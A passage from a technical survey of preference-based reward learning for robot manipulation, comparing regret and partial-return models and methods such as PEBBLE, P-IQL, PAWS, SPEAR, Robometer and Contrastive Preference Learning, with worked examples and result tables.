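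These results don't transfer directly to robots. The game is deterministic, so it can't show how people judge luck, and the exclusions left only people who understood the task well. Regret is also expensive to compute while learning a reward, because the optimal values change whenever the reward estimate does. Knox and colleagues approximated them using a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward with only six features. A robot arm working from camera images has no comparable shortcut. (Contrastive Preference Learning avoids the problem by using regret to train the policy directly.)

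### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return have worked so well, even if partial return describes people poorly. The partial return and regret models both add up one number per step in each segment and put the difference between the two segments' sums through the logistic function. If the labels follow regret, a network trained on them learns the optimal advantage, even if its designer calls the output a reward. Reinforcement learning then maximises the sum of the advantages.

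If the advantages are learned perfectly, this mistake is harmless because the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages, so a policy's total advantage is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only if the policy always takes a best action.

The mistake can even speed up learning. If a gripper approaches a drawer handle badly, the true reward may not reflect this until the drawer fails to open hundreds of steps later, whereas the advantage penalises it immediately. In simulated grid worlds, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) note in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the rewards learned by Christiano and colleagues also reflected anticipated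 future reward, which fits this explanation.

Using learned advantages as rewards can still cause trouble if they contain errors. If the best actions have a learned advantage of +0.1 instead of 0, an agent may go in circles, collecting 0.1 per step and never finishing. If the value is −0.1, the agent may end the attempt as soon as possible, even by failing. Knox and colleagues compared this approach with choosing the action that had the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those they could predict which approach did better from whether the agent could profit by going in circles and whether the task was one it should finish.

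Extending clips beyond the end of the task with extra steps worth 0 is a partial remedy. It pulls the best learned advantage in each state towards 0, but not exactly to 0. A fixed attempt length also makes a constant error harmless, but it doesn't help if the errors vary and make some states look more rewarding than others.

These experiments used artificial labels that followed the regret model, so they show how partial return can succeed, but not that it succeeded in robotics for the same reason. Knox and colleagues warn against treating the result as a reason to trust partial return. They recommend using the learned advantage to choose actions directly, without further reinforcement learning, if labels follow regret.

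### Skill, luck and mistaken beliefs

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely when they know little about the task. Knox and colleagues partly tested this by choosing a layout for the delivery game in which bad moves were easy to spot but the best move usually wasn't. The regret model still predicted choices better. But someone judging how a robot should grip an unfamiliar object may know much less about what is possible.

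*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a model that is less demanding for the labeller. A clip's score is the reward within it plus the future reward that the labeller expects from the policy shown, with some allowance for error. The labeller has to imagine how this particular robot will continue, rather than how a perfect one would. The model also explains why a labeller would prefer a clip of a robot moving towards a goal to one of it moving away, even when the average distance from the goal is the same in both.

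Luck raises a different problem. Under the regret model, the two identical pushes on the stiff button are equally good, even though only one worked. People may well prefer the one that worked. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is put. An alternative that counts outcomes is the *change in expected return*:

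score = sum of rewards + V*(end) − V*(start)

In a deterministic task, the change in expected return is regret with its sign reversed. When transitions are random, it also counts good luck in a path's favor. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by adding tunnels to the delivery game that sent the van to a random exit. When people were asked only which path they preferred, the change in expected return matched 67.8% of their labels and regret matched 65.9%. The gap is small and only ten people took part, so the question remains open.

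People may also be wrong about what will happen after a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot searching for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that the robot can leave by the left edge and reappear on the right may prefer a clip in which it moves left. If the learning program uses the grid's true rules, which don't allow this, and assumes that the person believes them too, the regret model leads it to infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

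They propose the *bootstrapped return* instead:

score = sum of rewards + V(end)

V is the labeller's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The program learns the reward and V together, so it can attribute the preference for moving left to the labeller's belief about what comes next. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this can separate goals from beliefs. Their proof assumes that the labeller's goals can be expressed as a reward, that the labeller prefers whichever clip has the better imagined continuation, and that the labeller doesn't expect any clip to have a permanent effect on the long-run future. The last assumption is questionable for a robot that can break things.

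The bootstrapped model can also learn from people who follow partial return, because V can be zero everywhere. It can learn from people who follow regret only if their beliefs are correct. But if people follow bootstrapped return, a program that assumes partial return may rate a useless action highly just because clips containing it often end in a promising state.

This flexibility requires a lot of data. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the estimated reward to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their program estimated every square separately, so a neural network that generalises between similar states might need fewer. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancelled out.

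Neither the bootstrapped return nor the score from Assmus and colleagues includes the value of the starting state. A gripper that begins on the handle and does nothing useful could therefore score higher than one that makes excellent progress from across the table. Knox and colleagues tested a similar score, using optimal values, on their human labels. Regret led to policies that were at least as good, which suggests that the starting state matters.

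### Changing how people choose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow a given model, rather than looking for a model that fits people better. They ran three experiments with the delivery game. In one, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, which is possible only when the true reward is known. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these scores and gave them practice with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

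The table shows the percentage of labels that agreed with each model, first in a control group and then in the group encouraged to follow that model. The display experiment had about 40 people per group, and the other experiments had nine or ten.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, then labelling the same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
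| Training, then labelling a different game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

In every control group, more labels agreed with regret than with partial return. This supports the 2022 result, although the percentages depend on which pairs the researchers chose. Changing the question clearly moved people towards partial return but had no significant effect on agreement with regret, which had less room to increase because it was already higher.

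Training people to use regret worked in the game they trained on, but not in a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason. People trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return, and felt less able to work out the score. Yet they agreed with the rule more, rating it 6.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for partial return. People may find it natural to judge regret visually, even if calculating it tires them.

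Changing the question people are asked is the easiest of these methods for a robotics team to try, but the evidence comes from small groups labelling grid games. In the experiment that tested this change, the researchers removed the data of 33 of the 60 people, mainly for poor understanding or inattention. They name robotics as a setting for future tests.

Closer agreement with a model usually led to better learned rewards, except after partial return training in the original game. People followed the model much more closely, but the policies learned from their labels were often poor. This is probably because partial return can't identify a constant shift in reward, and the dataset had too few of the pairs needed to show whether finishing early was good. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs in which only one clip reached the goal, with labels calculated from the true reward,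 partial return produced near-optimal policies more often.

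## Can a score learned from whole segments guide single steps?

Each label compares two clips, so it provides information only about their total scores, whether those are sums of reward or advantage. A robot arm, however, chooses one movement at a time. The longest-established method first fits a score to the comparisons, then runs reinforcement learning with that score as the reward for each step. This works well enough to be a standard baseline, but the labels only loosely constrain the scores of individual steps.

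### Collecting labels while the robot practises

Christiano and colleagues ran the stages of the online cycle at the same time, so the robot kept practising while people labelled clips and the program refitted the reward. The program estimated the reward by averaging three networks, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons. It chose pairs for people to compare by drawing ten times as many as it needed and keeping those on which the networks' predictions differed most, although this rule made performance worse on some tasks.

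A reward that changes during training causes a problem for reinforcement learning, because the scores attached to old attempts go out of date. Christiano and colleagues therefore used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from the current policy's attempts and then discard them. However, the robot has to keep producing new attempts.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the old attempts and rescored them. Their method works as follows:

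1. Before anyone gives a label, the robot explores. Its reward at this stage is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in its memory, so unfamiliar positions earn more.
2. A person or an oracle compares pairs of clips, and three reward networks fit the answers.
3. The program uses the new reward to rescore every step in memory.
4. The policy trains on this memory with Soft Actor-Critic, an *off-policy* algorithm, which means that it can reuse old attempts. The algorithm fits a Q-function to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high Q-values while keeping some randomness.

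Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. Both PEBBLE and the earlier method train a policy and three reward networks. PEBBLE also trains a Q-function and keeps a slowly changing copy of it for stability, while the earlier method trains whatever value estimate its reinforcement learning algorithm needs.

With oracle labels, PEBBLE matched Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward on six Meta-World tasks. It also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip from 50 human comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. In a test on a four-legged walker, rescoring the memory improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase improved it further, partly by giving the labeller more varied behaviour to compare.

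Manipulation can still take many labels. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) measured PEBBLE's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over all of training. For pressing a button, the share was 0.37 with 2,500 oracle labels and 0.66 with 10,000. For sweeping an object into a hole, it was 0.15 and 0.28 with the same label counts. By comparison, a two-legged walker reached 0.74 with 500 labels. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, one person would need between 8 and 14 hours to provide 10,000 labels.

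### Learning from a fixed dataset with P-IQL

The offline version of the pipeline is usually called P-IQL. It fits a reward network to the comparisons, scores every recorded step with that network, and then trains a policy on the scored recordings with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an algorithm by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine.

Ordinary Q-learning updates each Q-value using the best-looking action in the next state. When it learns offline, that action may not appear in any recording, and its Q-value is then a guess. IQL avoids this by evaluating only recorded actions. It trains a value network V on the Q-values of those actions and penalises errors more when V is too low, so V leans towards the better recorded actions. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight of 0.7 for these errors and 0.3 for errors where V is too high. If a state has two equally common recorded actions with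 Q-values of 0 and 1, these weights set V to 0.7, whereas ordinary regression would set it to 0.5.

The Q-network then fits the reward plus the discounted V of the next state. Finally, the policy learns by behaviour cloning on the recorded actions, with weights that grow exponentially with Q − V and so favour the better actions. P-IQL therefore trains four networks, one each for the reward, the Q-function, the value function and the policy.

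Researchers use the name for slightly different methods. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) fits a reward under the partial return model and passes it to IQL. Taranovic and colleagues instead fit an advantage and use it as IQL's reward, which is harmless if the advantage is accurate but can cause problems if it isn't.

Kim and colleagues showed that the basic pipeline can work for manipulation. They labelled 100 or 500 pairs for each of four datasets in which a simulated arm lifts a block or moves a can. IQL succeeded 72.8% of the time with an ordinary learned reward and 78.6% of the time with the true reward.

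### What the labels leave open

Metcalf and colleagues point out that the loss covers whole segments, while the reward network scores each state and action independently. Suppose that two clips of the drawer task each have five steps. In clip A, the fingers close around the handle. In clip B, they close in empty air. A person prefers A. Here are three ways to score the steps:

| Scoring | Clip | Approach | Align | Close | Pull | Pause | Sum |
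|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp decides | A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Spread evenly | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| | B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Misplaced | A | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | B | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The sums differ by 3 under all three scorings, so each gives A a 0.95 chance of being preferred and has a loss of 0.05. Training on this label therefore doesn't favour any of them, even though the misplaced scoring penalises the good grasp and rewards closing on air.

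Training raises the score of every step in A by the same amount and lowers the score of every step in B by that amount, so the gradient doesn't identify the important step either. If each step had a separate score starting from zero, training would produce the even scoring, which gives the pause as much credit as the grasp.

Misplaced scores can do damage because reinforcement learning can recombine and repeat steps. If the robot could only replay whole clips, they would do little damage, since the totals are right. Under the misplaced scoring, a robot that kept closing its fingers on air could collect 3 points per step, or 15 in five steps, while the clip that the person preferred earns 2.

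Using many comparisons reduces the ambiguity, because the network gives similar scores to similar steps. If good approaches are equally common in preferred and rejected segments, the increases and decreases in their scores roughly cancel, while a good grasp that occurs mainly in preferred segments still gets a higher score. This fails when steps always occur together. If every arm that approaches well also grasps well, the labels can't show how much each step contributed to the preference. The number of labels is also small relative to the number of steps. If no segment is used twice, 500 comparisons of 64-step segments provide only 500 labels for determining 64,000 step scores.

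Shorter clips leave less room for error in scoring single steps, and a clip of one step leaves none. But people need context to judge a clip, and with very short ones they spent most of their time working out what was going on, Christiano and colleagues found. Longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Lee and colleagues also got better results from longer segments than from single steps on the four-legged walker.

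Another way to get more from each label is to train part of the reward network to predict an encoding of the next state from the current state and action. Metcalf and colleagues do this using every step the robot has taken, labelled or not, so that actions with similar consequences should get similar scores. With 50 labels, this raised the two-legged walker's return from 0.21 to between 0.62 and 0.66 of the return from training on the true reward. The gains in manipulation were less reliable. With 10,000 labels, one version raised the sweeping score from 0.28 to 0.47 but left button pressing almost unchanged, and another version's scores collapsed on both tasks.

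### Rewards that depend on history

Kim and colleagues object to two assumptions in the usual formula: that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally towards a person's judgement. Their Preference Transformer replaces the plain sum with

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

where H is the length of the segment. The reward rₜ depends on all the steps up to t. The weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, including what happens after t, so a step can gain importance because of its consequences.

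Two components compute these numbers. A *causal transformer*, the kind of network used in language models, turns the segment into one vector per step, using only that step and earlier ones. An attention layer then computes a reward rₜ, a *query* and a *key* from each vector. For each step i, the layer compares i's query with the keys of all H steps and converts the matches into fractions that sum to one. The weight wₜ is the average fraction that step t receives, so the weights also sum to one and the score is a weighted average of the rewards. If all the weights are equal and the rewards don't depend on earlier steps, this reduces to the usual model apart from a constant scale.

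The network trains with the same cross-entropy loss as before. In simulated mazes, its weights spiked at events that matter to a viewer, such as a four-legged robot turning towards the goal or flipping over. The one-legged robot also learned to do double backflips using this network and 300 comparisons. A reward without history failed because the current pose doesn't show how many rotations the robot has completed.

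However, the program passes only rₜ to IQL, so the weights play no part in training the policy. Kim and colleagues leave their use in reinforcement learning to future work. The two stages can therefore rank clips differently. Suppose that in a five-step clip, a grasp has a weight of 0.6 and a reward of 2, while every other step has a weight of 0.1 and a reward of −1. The weighted score is 0.8, so this clip should rank above one in which every reward is 0. But its unweighted sum is −2, so reinforcement learning would favour the other clip. IQL's policy and value networks also receive only the current state, so they can't track the history on which the reward depends.

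The table shows results averaged over eight runs, all using human labels and IQL. The maze figures are scores relative to an expert, and the manipulation figures are success rates.

| Reward given to IQL | Mazes | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 58.8 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary learned reward | 20.2 | 72.8 |
| Learned reward with history, equal weights | 24.3 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 74.7 |

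The improvement is large in the mazes but only two points in manipulation, where the ordinary reward did better on one of the four datasets. These results give little reason to expect that history and weights will help a robot arm working at a table, where the state usually shows how far the task has progressed. The labels also came from the researchers, who knew the tasks well.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) combines all the preferred clips into a single vector, rather than scoring each clip as a sum of step rewards. It rewards each step according to how closely the attempt so far resembles that vector. On simulated control benchmarks, these rewards matched the true step rewards better than those of earlier methods at every rate of labelling error tested, and performance stayed stable with up to 20% of the labels wrong. Separating the preferred clips from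 their partners loses information, because a mediocre clip counts as preferred whenever its partner was worse.

### Weighting whole segments

Taranovic and colleagues accept that the step scores are unreliable and avoid using them one at a time. Their method, PAWS, fits an advantage function A(s, a) under the regret model, so the score of a segment τ is A(τ), the sum of A(sₜ, aₜ) over its steps. Up to this point, it faces the same ambiguity as any other method that adds up step scores. The difference lies in how the policy learns. PAWS looks for a new distribution p over the recorded segments that has the highest possible average advantage without moving too far from the original distribution p_D:

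maximise E[A(τ)] subject to KL(p ‖ p_D) ≤ ε

Without the limit ε, the answer would put all the probability on the single best-scoring segment. With it, the solution has the same form as the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO:

p*(τ) ∝ p_D(τ) exp(A(τ)/λ)

The number λ depends on ε, and a tighter limit means a larger λ. PAWS then fits a policy to this distribution. The transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, so they drop out and leave a weighted form of behaviour cloning:

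maximise the sum over segments of exp(A(τ)/λ) × [sum over steps of log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Every action in a segment gets the same weight. Suppose the clips from the drawer example were PAWS segments and λ = 1. Each action in clip A would have a weight of exp(2), or 7.4, and each action in clip B a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37. This would be true under all three scorings, because only the sums matter. PAWS also needs just two networks, an advantage function and a policy. (Contrastive Preference Learning needs only the policy.)

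Reweighting whole trajectories by their returns favours lucky ones, as in the stiff button example. PAWS largely avoids this by using advantages, which don't depend on whether the button happens to go down. But if labellers prefer segments that were merely lucky, the learned advantage can still partly reflect that luck.

#### Choosing λ by effective sample size

If λ is too large, the weights are almost equal and the policy copies bad segments along with good ones. If λ is too small, a few segments dominate. One could choose ε and calculate λ from it, but a sensible ε varies with the number of action dimensions and the amount of data. Taranovic and colleagues instead choose how many segments should effectively contribute. With wᵢ = exp(A(τᵢ)/λ) as the weight of segment i, the *effective sample size* is

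n_eff = (sum of wᵢ)² / (sum of wᵢ²)

For four segments, the effective sample size n_eff is 4 when the weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the others. For example, segments with advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have an n_eff of 3.95 at λ = 10, 2.1 at λ = 1 and 1.04 at λ = 0.25. The program searches for the λ that gives the target n_eff, which was 10% of the segments for the Meta-World tasks and 30% for the walking and running tasks.

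The best target depends on the amount of data. On three Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons, performance peaked at a target of 10%. With 50 comparisons, a substantially larger share worked better, because 10% of the smaller dataset is too little to train a policy. This suggests setting an absolute number of segments instead of a percentage. The main experiments used 10% for both amounts of data, so the results with 50 comparisons may understate how well PAWS can perform.

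### Does the segment weighting cause the improvement?

To test this, Taranovic and colleagues kept the learned advantage but weighted each action by its own score instead of the segment's total. They used two kinds of advantage function, a simple network that scores each step separately and a transformer that processes all the steps in a segment together. The table gives average success rates on ten Meta-World tasks.

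| Comparisons | Simple network, segment weights | Simple network, step weights | Transformer, segment weights | Transformer, step weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 40% | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | 78% | 67% | 78% | 63% |

With 500 comparisons, segment weights raised success by 11 points for the simple network and 15 for the transformer. The two networks performed almost equally well when the weights covered whole segments. On peg insertion, which requires precise movements, the transformer's success rose from 55% to 81%. On lever pulling, however, the two kinds of weight differed little.

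Segment length matters in the way the ambiguity argument predicts. Step weights and segment weights are identical when segments are one step long. As segments got longer, the policies trained with step weights deteriorated sharply, mostly by a length of about 16 steps, while those trained with segment weights were much more stable. The researchers used more comparisons for shorter segments to keep the number of labelled steps roughly constant.

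A further experiment separates the effect on the policy from the effect on the advantage function. Taranovic and colleagues trained one advantage function on 64-step segments, then calculated the weights over shorter and shorter stretches:

| Steps sharing a weight | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 78.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% | 64.3% |

The advantage function is the same throughout, so the decline comes from relying on smaller parts of its output. At eight steps, the success rate is almost as low as with single-step weights.

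However, the dataset's design strongly favours this result. Each task had equal numbers of segments from four policies, saved at different stages of training. For drawer opening, the policies' success rates were 8%, 61%, 76% and 91%. A segment from the best policy is likely to be good throughout, so a learner can do well by identifying which policy produced it. Adding up 64 uncertain step scores identifies the policy much more reliably than using one. Taranovic and colleagues reasonably argue that the design resembles data from human operators with different levels of skill. They also expect single-step weights to do better when quality varies from one action to the next, as it does when researchers create poor behaviour by adding random noise to an expert's actions.

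The researchers also tested how closely the learned policies matched the expert in ranking individual actions. Within each of 1,000 segments per task, they ranked the actions by probability under the expert policy and under the learned policy, then measured the rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). The correlation averaged 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with step weights. Results varied widely by task, from 0.57 for closing a tap to −0.26 for pulling a lever. PAWS therefore improves credit assignment somewhat, but it succeeds mostly because it depends less on accurate step scores.

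The main limit of PAWS is that it can't separate good and bad actions within a segment. If an arm approaches a handle perfectly and then fumbles the grasp, PAWS copies both with equal weight. Other segments can compensate if they show good grasps from similar positions. Taranovic and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning an adjustment for each step, but this would bring back some of the problem that segment weights avoid. They also tested PAWS with 50 comparisons from each of ten people. It succeeded about 57% of the time at pressing a button and 82% to 86% at opening a door, compared with 45% and 74% for behaviour cloning.

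### Comparing single images

The ambiguity disappears if each label concerns one moment. Wu and colleagues take this approach in SPEAR, where a vision-language model supplies the labels. In their simulated experiments, each "clip" was a single camera image, so its score was its reward and there was no sum to divide between steps. But a single image can't show whether the gripper is moving towards the handle or away from it, or how fast.

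Wu and colleagues tested five vision-language models on pairs of images from the same recording to measure how much similar images hinder the labelling. When the images were one to five frames apart, the models made no choice 76% of the time, and only 62% of their choices were correct. When the images were more than 30 frames apart, the models made no choice 28% of the time, and their choices were almost always correct.

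The small network that predicts whether the vision-language model will answer compares overall features of the two images and local details, such as whether the gripper is slightly open. The program multiplies the predicted probability of an answer by the information expected from it, then picks a varied set of high-scoring pairs. The vision-language model describes each image separately before comparing them, because when it was shown both together, it favoured the second and mixed up their contents.

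The program trains the policy with Soft Actor-Critic, as in PEBBLE. When the return from the rough coded reward stops improving, the program switches to the reward learned from comparisons. After the switch, it sometimes lets a random policy control the arm, though less and less often, so that the arm keeps reaching new positions.

For drawer opening without the rough reward, SPEAR reached 30% success after 960 queries, 30% of which went unanswered. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that chose pairs at random, needed 1,640 queries, and 56% went unanswered. SPEAR used 676 usable answers and RL-VLM-F used 729, so most of the saving in queries came from avoiding unanswerable questions. Training time also fell, from 13.6 hours with RL-VLM-F to 9.1 with SPEAR. With all its components, SPEAR opened the drawer 86% of the time, compared with 34% for RL-VLM-F. Across all six tasks, SPEAR averaged about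 89% success, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F.

In tests with a simulated labeller designed to make the same kinds of mistakes as the vision-language models, exploration mattered as well as the choice of questions. The success rate at drawer opening was 25% with neither the rough reward nor the random policy, 67% with only the rough reward, 74% with only the random policy, and 88% with both.

Wu and colleagues also trained a physical arm from scratch. It learned to open a drawer in 18,200 steps with 720 comparisons, to open a window in 16,600 steps with 660, and to push a ball in 12,600 steps with 500. Each step took about a second, so learning to open the drawer took roughly five hours of movement. Nobody had to label anything, but a person reset the object after every 50 steps, or about 364 times for the drawer. The researchers report when these policies converged, but not how often they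 succeeded.

### Reward models for many robots

The methods described so far learn a new reward for each task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model, *Robometer*, on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Robometer takes a video and an instruction, such as "open the drawer", and estimates after each frame how much of the task is complete. It builds on a vision-language model with four billion parameters.

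The model learns from both labels for single frames and comparisons of whole videos. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t has a progress target of t/T, so the halfway frame counts as 50% complete. This target is crude because it rises even while the demonstrator hesitates, but it gives the model direct information about single steps, which comparisons don't. The model also learns to predict at each frame whether the task has succeeded.

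Failed attempts have no obvious progress targets, and this is where comparisons help. Liang and colleagues created them without asking people for new preferences, in three ways:

- They paired a successful attempt, or one with a higher progress score, with a worse attempt at the same task.
- They paired videos of different tasks and marked the one that matched the instruction as better.
- They played part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work, and marked the normal version as better. The reversed frames also got falling progress targets.

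Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality. One output scores the frames, and another predicts which video is better. The comparison influences the frame scores indirectly, through the network that both outputs share, whereas in the Bradley-Terry pipeline it constrains their sum.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 976 new recordings, using two measures. The first is how well the final progress scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 means the ranking agrees perfectly with the outcomes and 0 means no agreement. The second is the average gap between the final scores of successful and failed attempts.

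| Training | Ranking agreement | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frame progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no recorded failures | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions gave rising scores to successful videos about equally well, so frame labels were enough for that. The comparisons taught the model to tell good attempts from bad ones, which a reward must do for a robot to learn from its own mistakes. The best competing model, RoboReward, had a ranking agreement of 0.50.

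These differences carried over to physical robots. Liang and colleagues used Robometer's scores to improve a pretrained policy on an object-moving task, and its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward's scores, it reached 55%. RoboReward often assigned the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the error. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between the two reward models is six successes.

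Robometer also tests its rewards by running IQL on a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations from a robot that wasn't in the training data. Across two tasks, its rewards led to an average of 2.4 times the success rate of whichever alternative did better on each task. They worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a reward 50 steps away 0.005 times the weight of an immediate one. With useful scores at every frame, the learner had less need to trace a distant success back to the actions that caused it.

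## How can a policy be trained directly on compared segments?

P-IQL and PAWS fit a score to the comparisons and then train a policy on that score. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), introduced by Hejna and colleagues, trains only a policy. Its loss closely resembles DPO's, but CPL assumes that people judge segments by regret instead of summed reward. Under that assumption, the right score for a segment is the sum of the policy's log-probabilities for its actions.

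### From regret to a loss on the policy

The derivation starts from the regret model, written in terms of optimal advantages A*:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of γᵗA*(sₜ, aₜ) over A − sum of γᵗA*(sₜ, aₜ) over B)

The next step is to express A* in terms of a policy. An ordinary optimal policy is no use for this, because it can always take the best action, and its probabilities then don't show how much worse the other actions are. Hejna and colleagues therefore use *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which pays the policy a bonus for staying random:

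maximise E[sum of γᵗ(r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ | sₜ))]

The term −log π is larger for less likely actions, and α sets the size of the bonus. Apart from a constant, this is the penalised objective behind DPO with a reference policy that makes every action equally likely. The same algebra gives

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a)/α), so A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Suppose α = 1 and, when the gripper is around the handle, the optimal policy closes the fingers with probability 0.8, waits with probability 0.15 and opens them with probability 0.05. The advantages of these actions are −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00. Even the best action has a negative advantage because the values now include the bonus for randomness. CPL's regret therefore differs slightly from the regret Knox and colleagues tested, but the difference disappears as α approaches zero.

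Replacing A* with α log π in the regret model, and training the policy to predict the labels, gives the CPL loss:

loss = −log σ(α × sum of γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the preferred segment − α × sum of γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the rejected segment)

The formula contains no reward, value or transition probability. As in behaviour cloning, training only requires the policy's probabilities for recorded actions.

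On Meta-World, Hejna and colleagues use a policy whose actions follow a normal distribution with fixed variance, and they replace log π(a | s) with minus the squared distance between the recorded action and the policy's mean action. They set α to 0.1, use segments of 64 steps and leave out the discount. If the average squared distance per step is 0.1 in the preferred segment and 0.5 in the rejected one, the scores are −0.64 and −3.2, and the observed choice has a probability of 0.93 under the policy. Training lowers the loss by moving the policy's actions towards those in the preferred segment and away from those in the rejected one.

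Training a single network saves computation. With camera images, CPL used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for P-IQL. However, CPL needs a lot of memory because its loss covers whole segments, so a batch of 96 comparisons contains 12,288 states.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the labeller's reward. The proof assumes an unlimited number of labels that follow the regret model exactly and cover every pair of possible segments. It also assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy. The learner must also know the labeller's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues acknowledge would be difficult for a person to communicate.

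These conditions are enough because the labels for two segments that differ only in their last action determine the difference between those actions' advantages. Comparing every action in a state this way determines all its advantages up to a shared constant. The constant is then fixed because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one, a constraint that a reward network doesn't have.

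The theorem doesn't require segments to start in the same state or finish the task. It also allows random transitions, because an action's advantage already averages over what might happen next. But the theorem applies only if labels follow regret. If people prefer a push on the stiff button because it worked, CPL has the same problem as DPO.

Another result is that, for any amount of data, the policy CPL learns is optimal for *some* reward. An unconstrained advantage network, like the one in PAWS, lacks this guarantee because its outputs may not be the optimal advantages of any reward. However, every policy π, even an untrained one, is optimal for some reward, since it is the maximum-entropy optimum for the reward α log π. The result therefore shows that CPL's implied advantages are valid, but not that they match what the labeller wants.

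DPO is the special case of CPL in which each segment is one step long, both segments start in the same state and the task ends after that step. The advantage is then the reward minus V*(s). Because V*(s) is the same for both actions, it cancels, and the regret model becomes the summed-reward model. Replacing the bonus for randomness with a penalty for leaving a reference policy then gives the DPO loss. With the same penalty and longer segments, CPL's score becomes a sum of log-ratios, which without a discount gives the trajectory-level DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues also tested this variant. Its formula is correct even for segments that start in different states, provided people judge by advantages in the penalised problem.

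### Why limited data leave many solutions

With limited data, many policies can achieve the lowest loss, just as many sets of step scores can fit the same labels. One dataset that Hejna and colleagues used has 10,000 comparisons between 20,000 segments, or 1.28 million steps. A change to the policy doesn't affect the loss if the difference in score between the two segments stays the same in all 10,000 comparisons.

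Even comparing every possible pair of segments can't fully determine the scores of individual steps. With 2,500 segments, there are about 3.1 million pairs, but they can establish at most 2,499 independent differences between segment scores, and the segments contain 160,000 steps. The extra labels do make those differences more precise, and CPL improved with more comparisons per segment on five of six tasks.

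Hejna and colleagues illustrate a more dangerous kind of ambiguity with one state and three actions. The labels compare only the first two actions, and people prefer each equally often. These two policies fit the labels equally well:

| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | CPL loss | Loss with bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with recorded actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
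| Favours the unrecorded action | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.43 |

Both policies give the first two actions equal probabilities, so both predict an even split. But the second policy usually takes an action that nobody has compared with anything. On a robot, that could be a movement that appears in no recording. Requiring the probabilities to add up to one doesn't prevent this, because the policy can move probability to unseen actions.

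The solution is a *bias term* λ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rejected segment's score:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred segment − λ × score of rejected segment)

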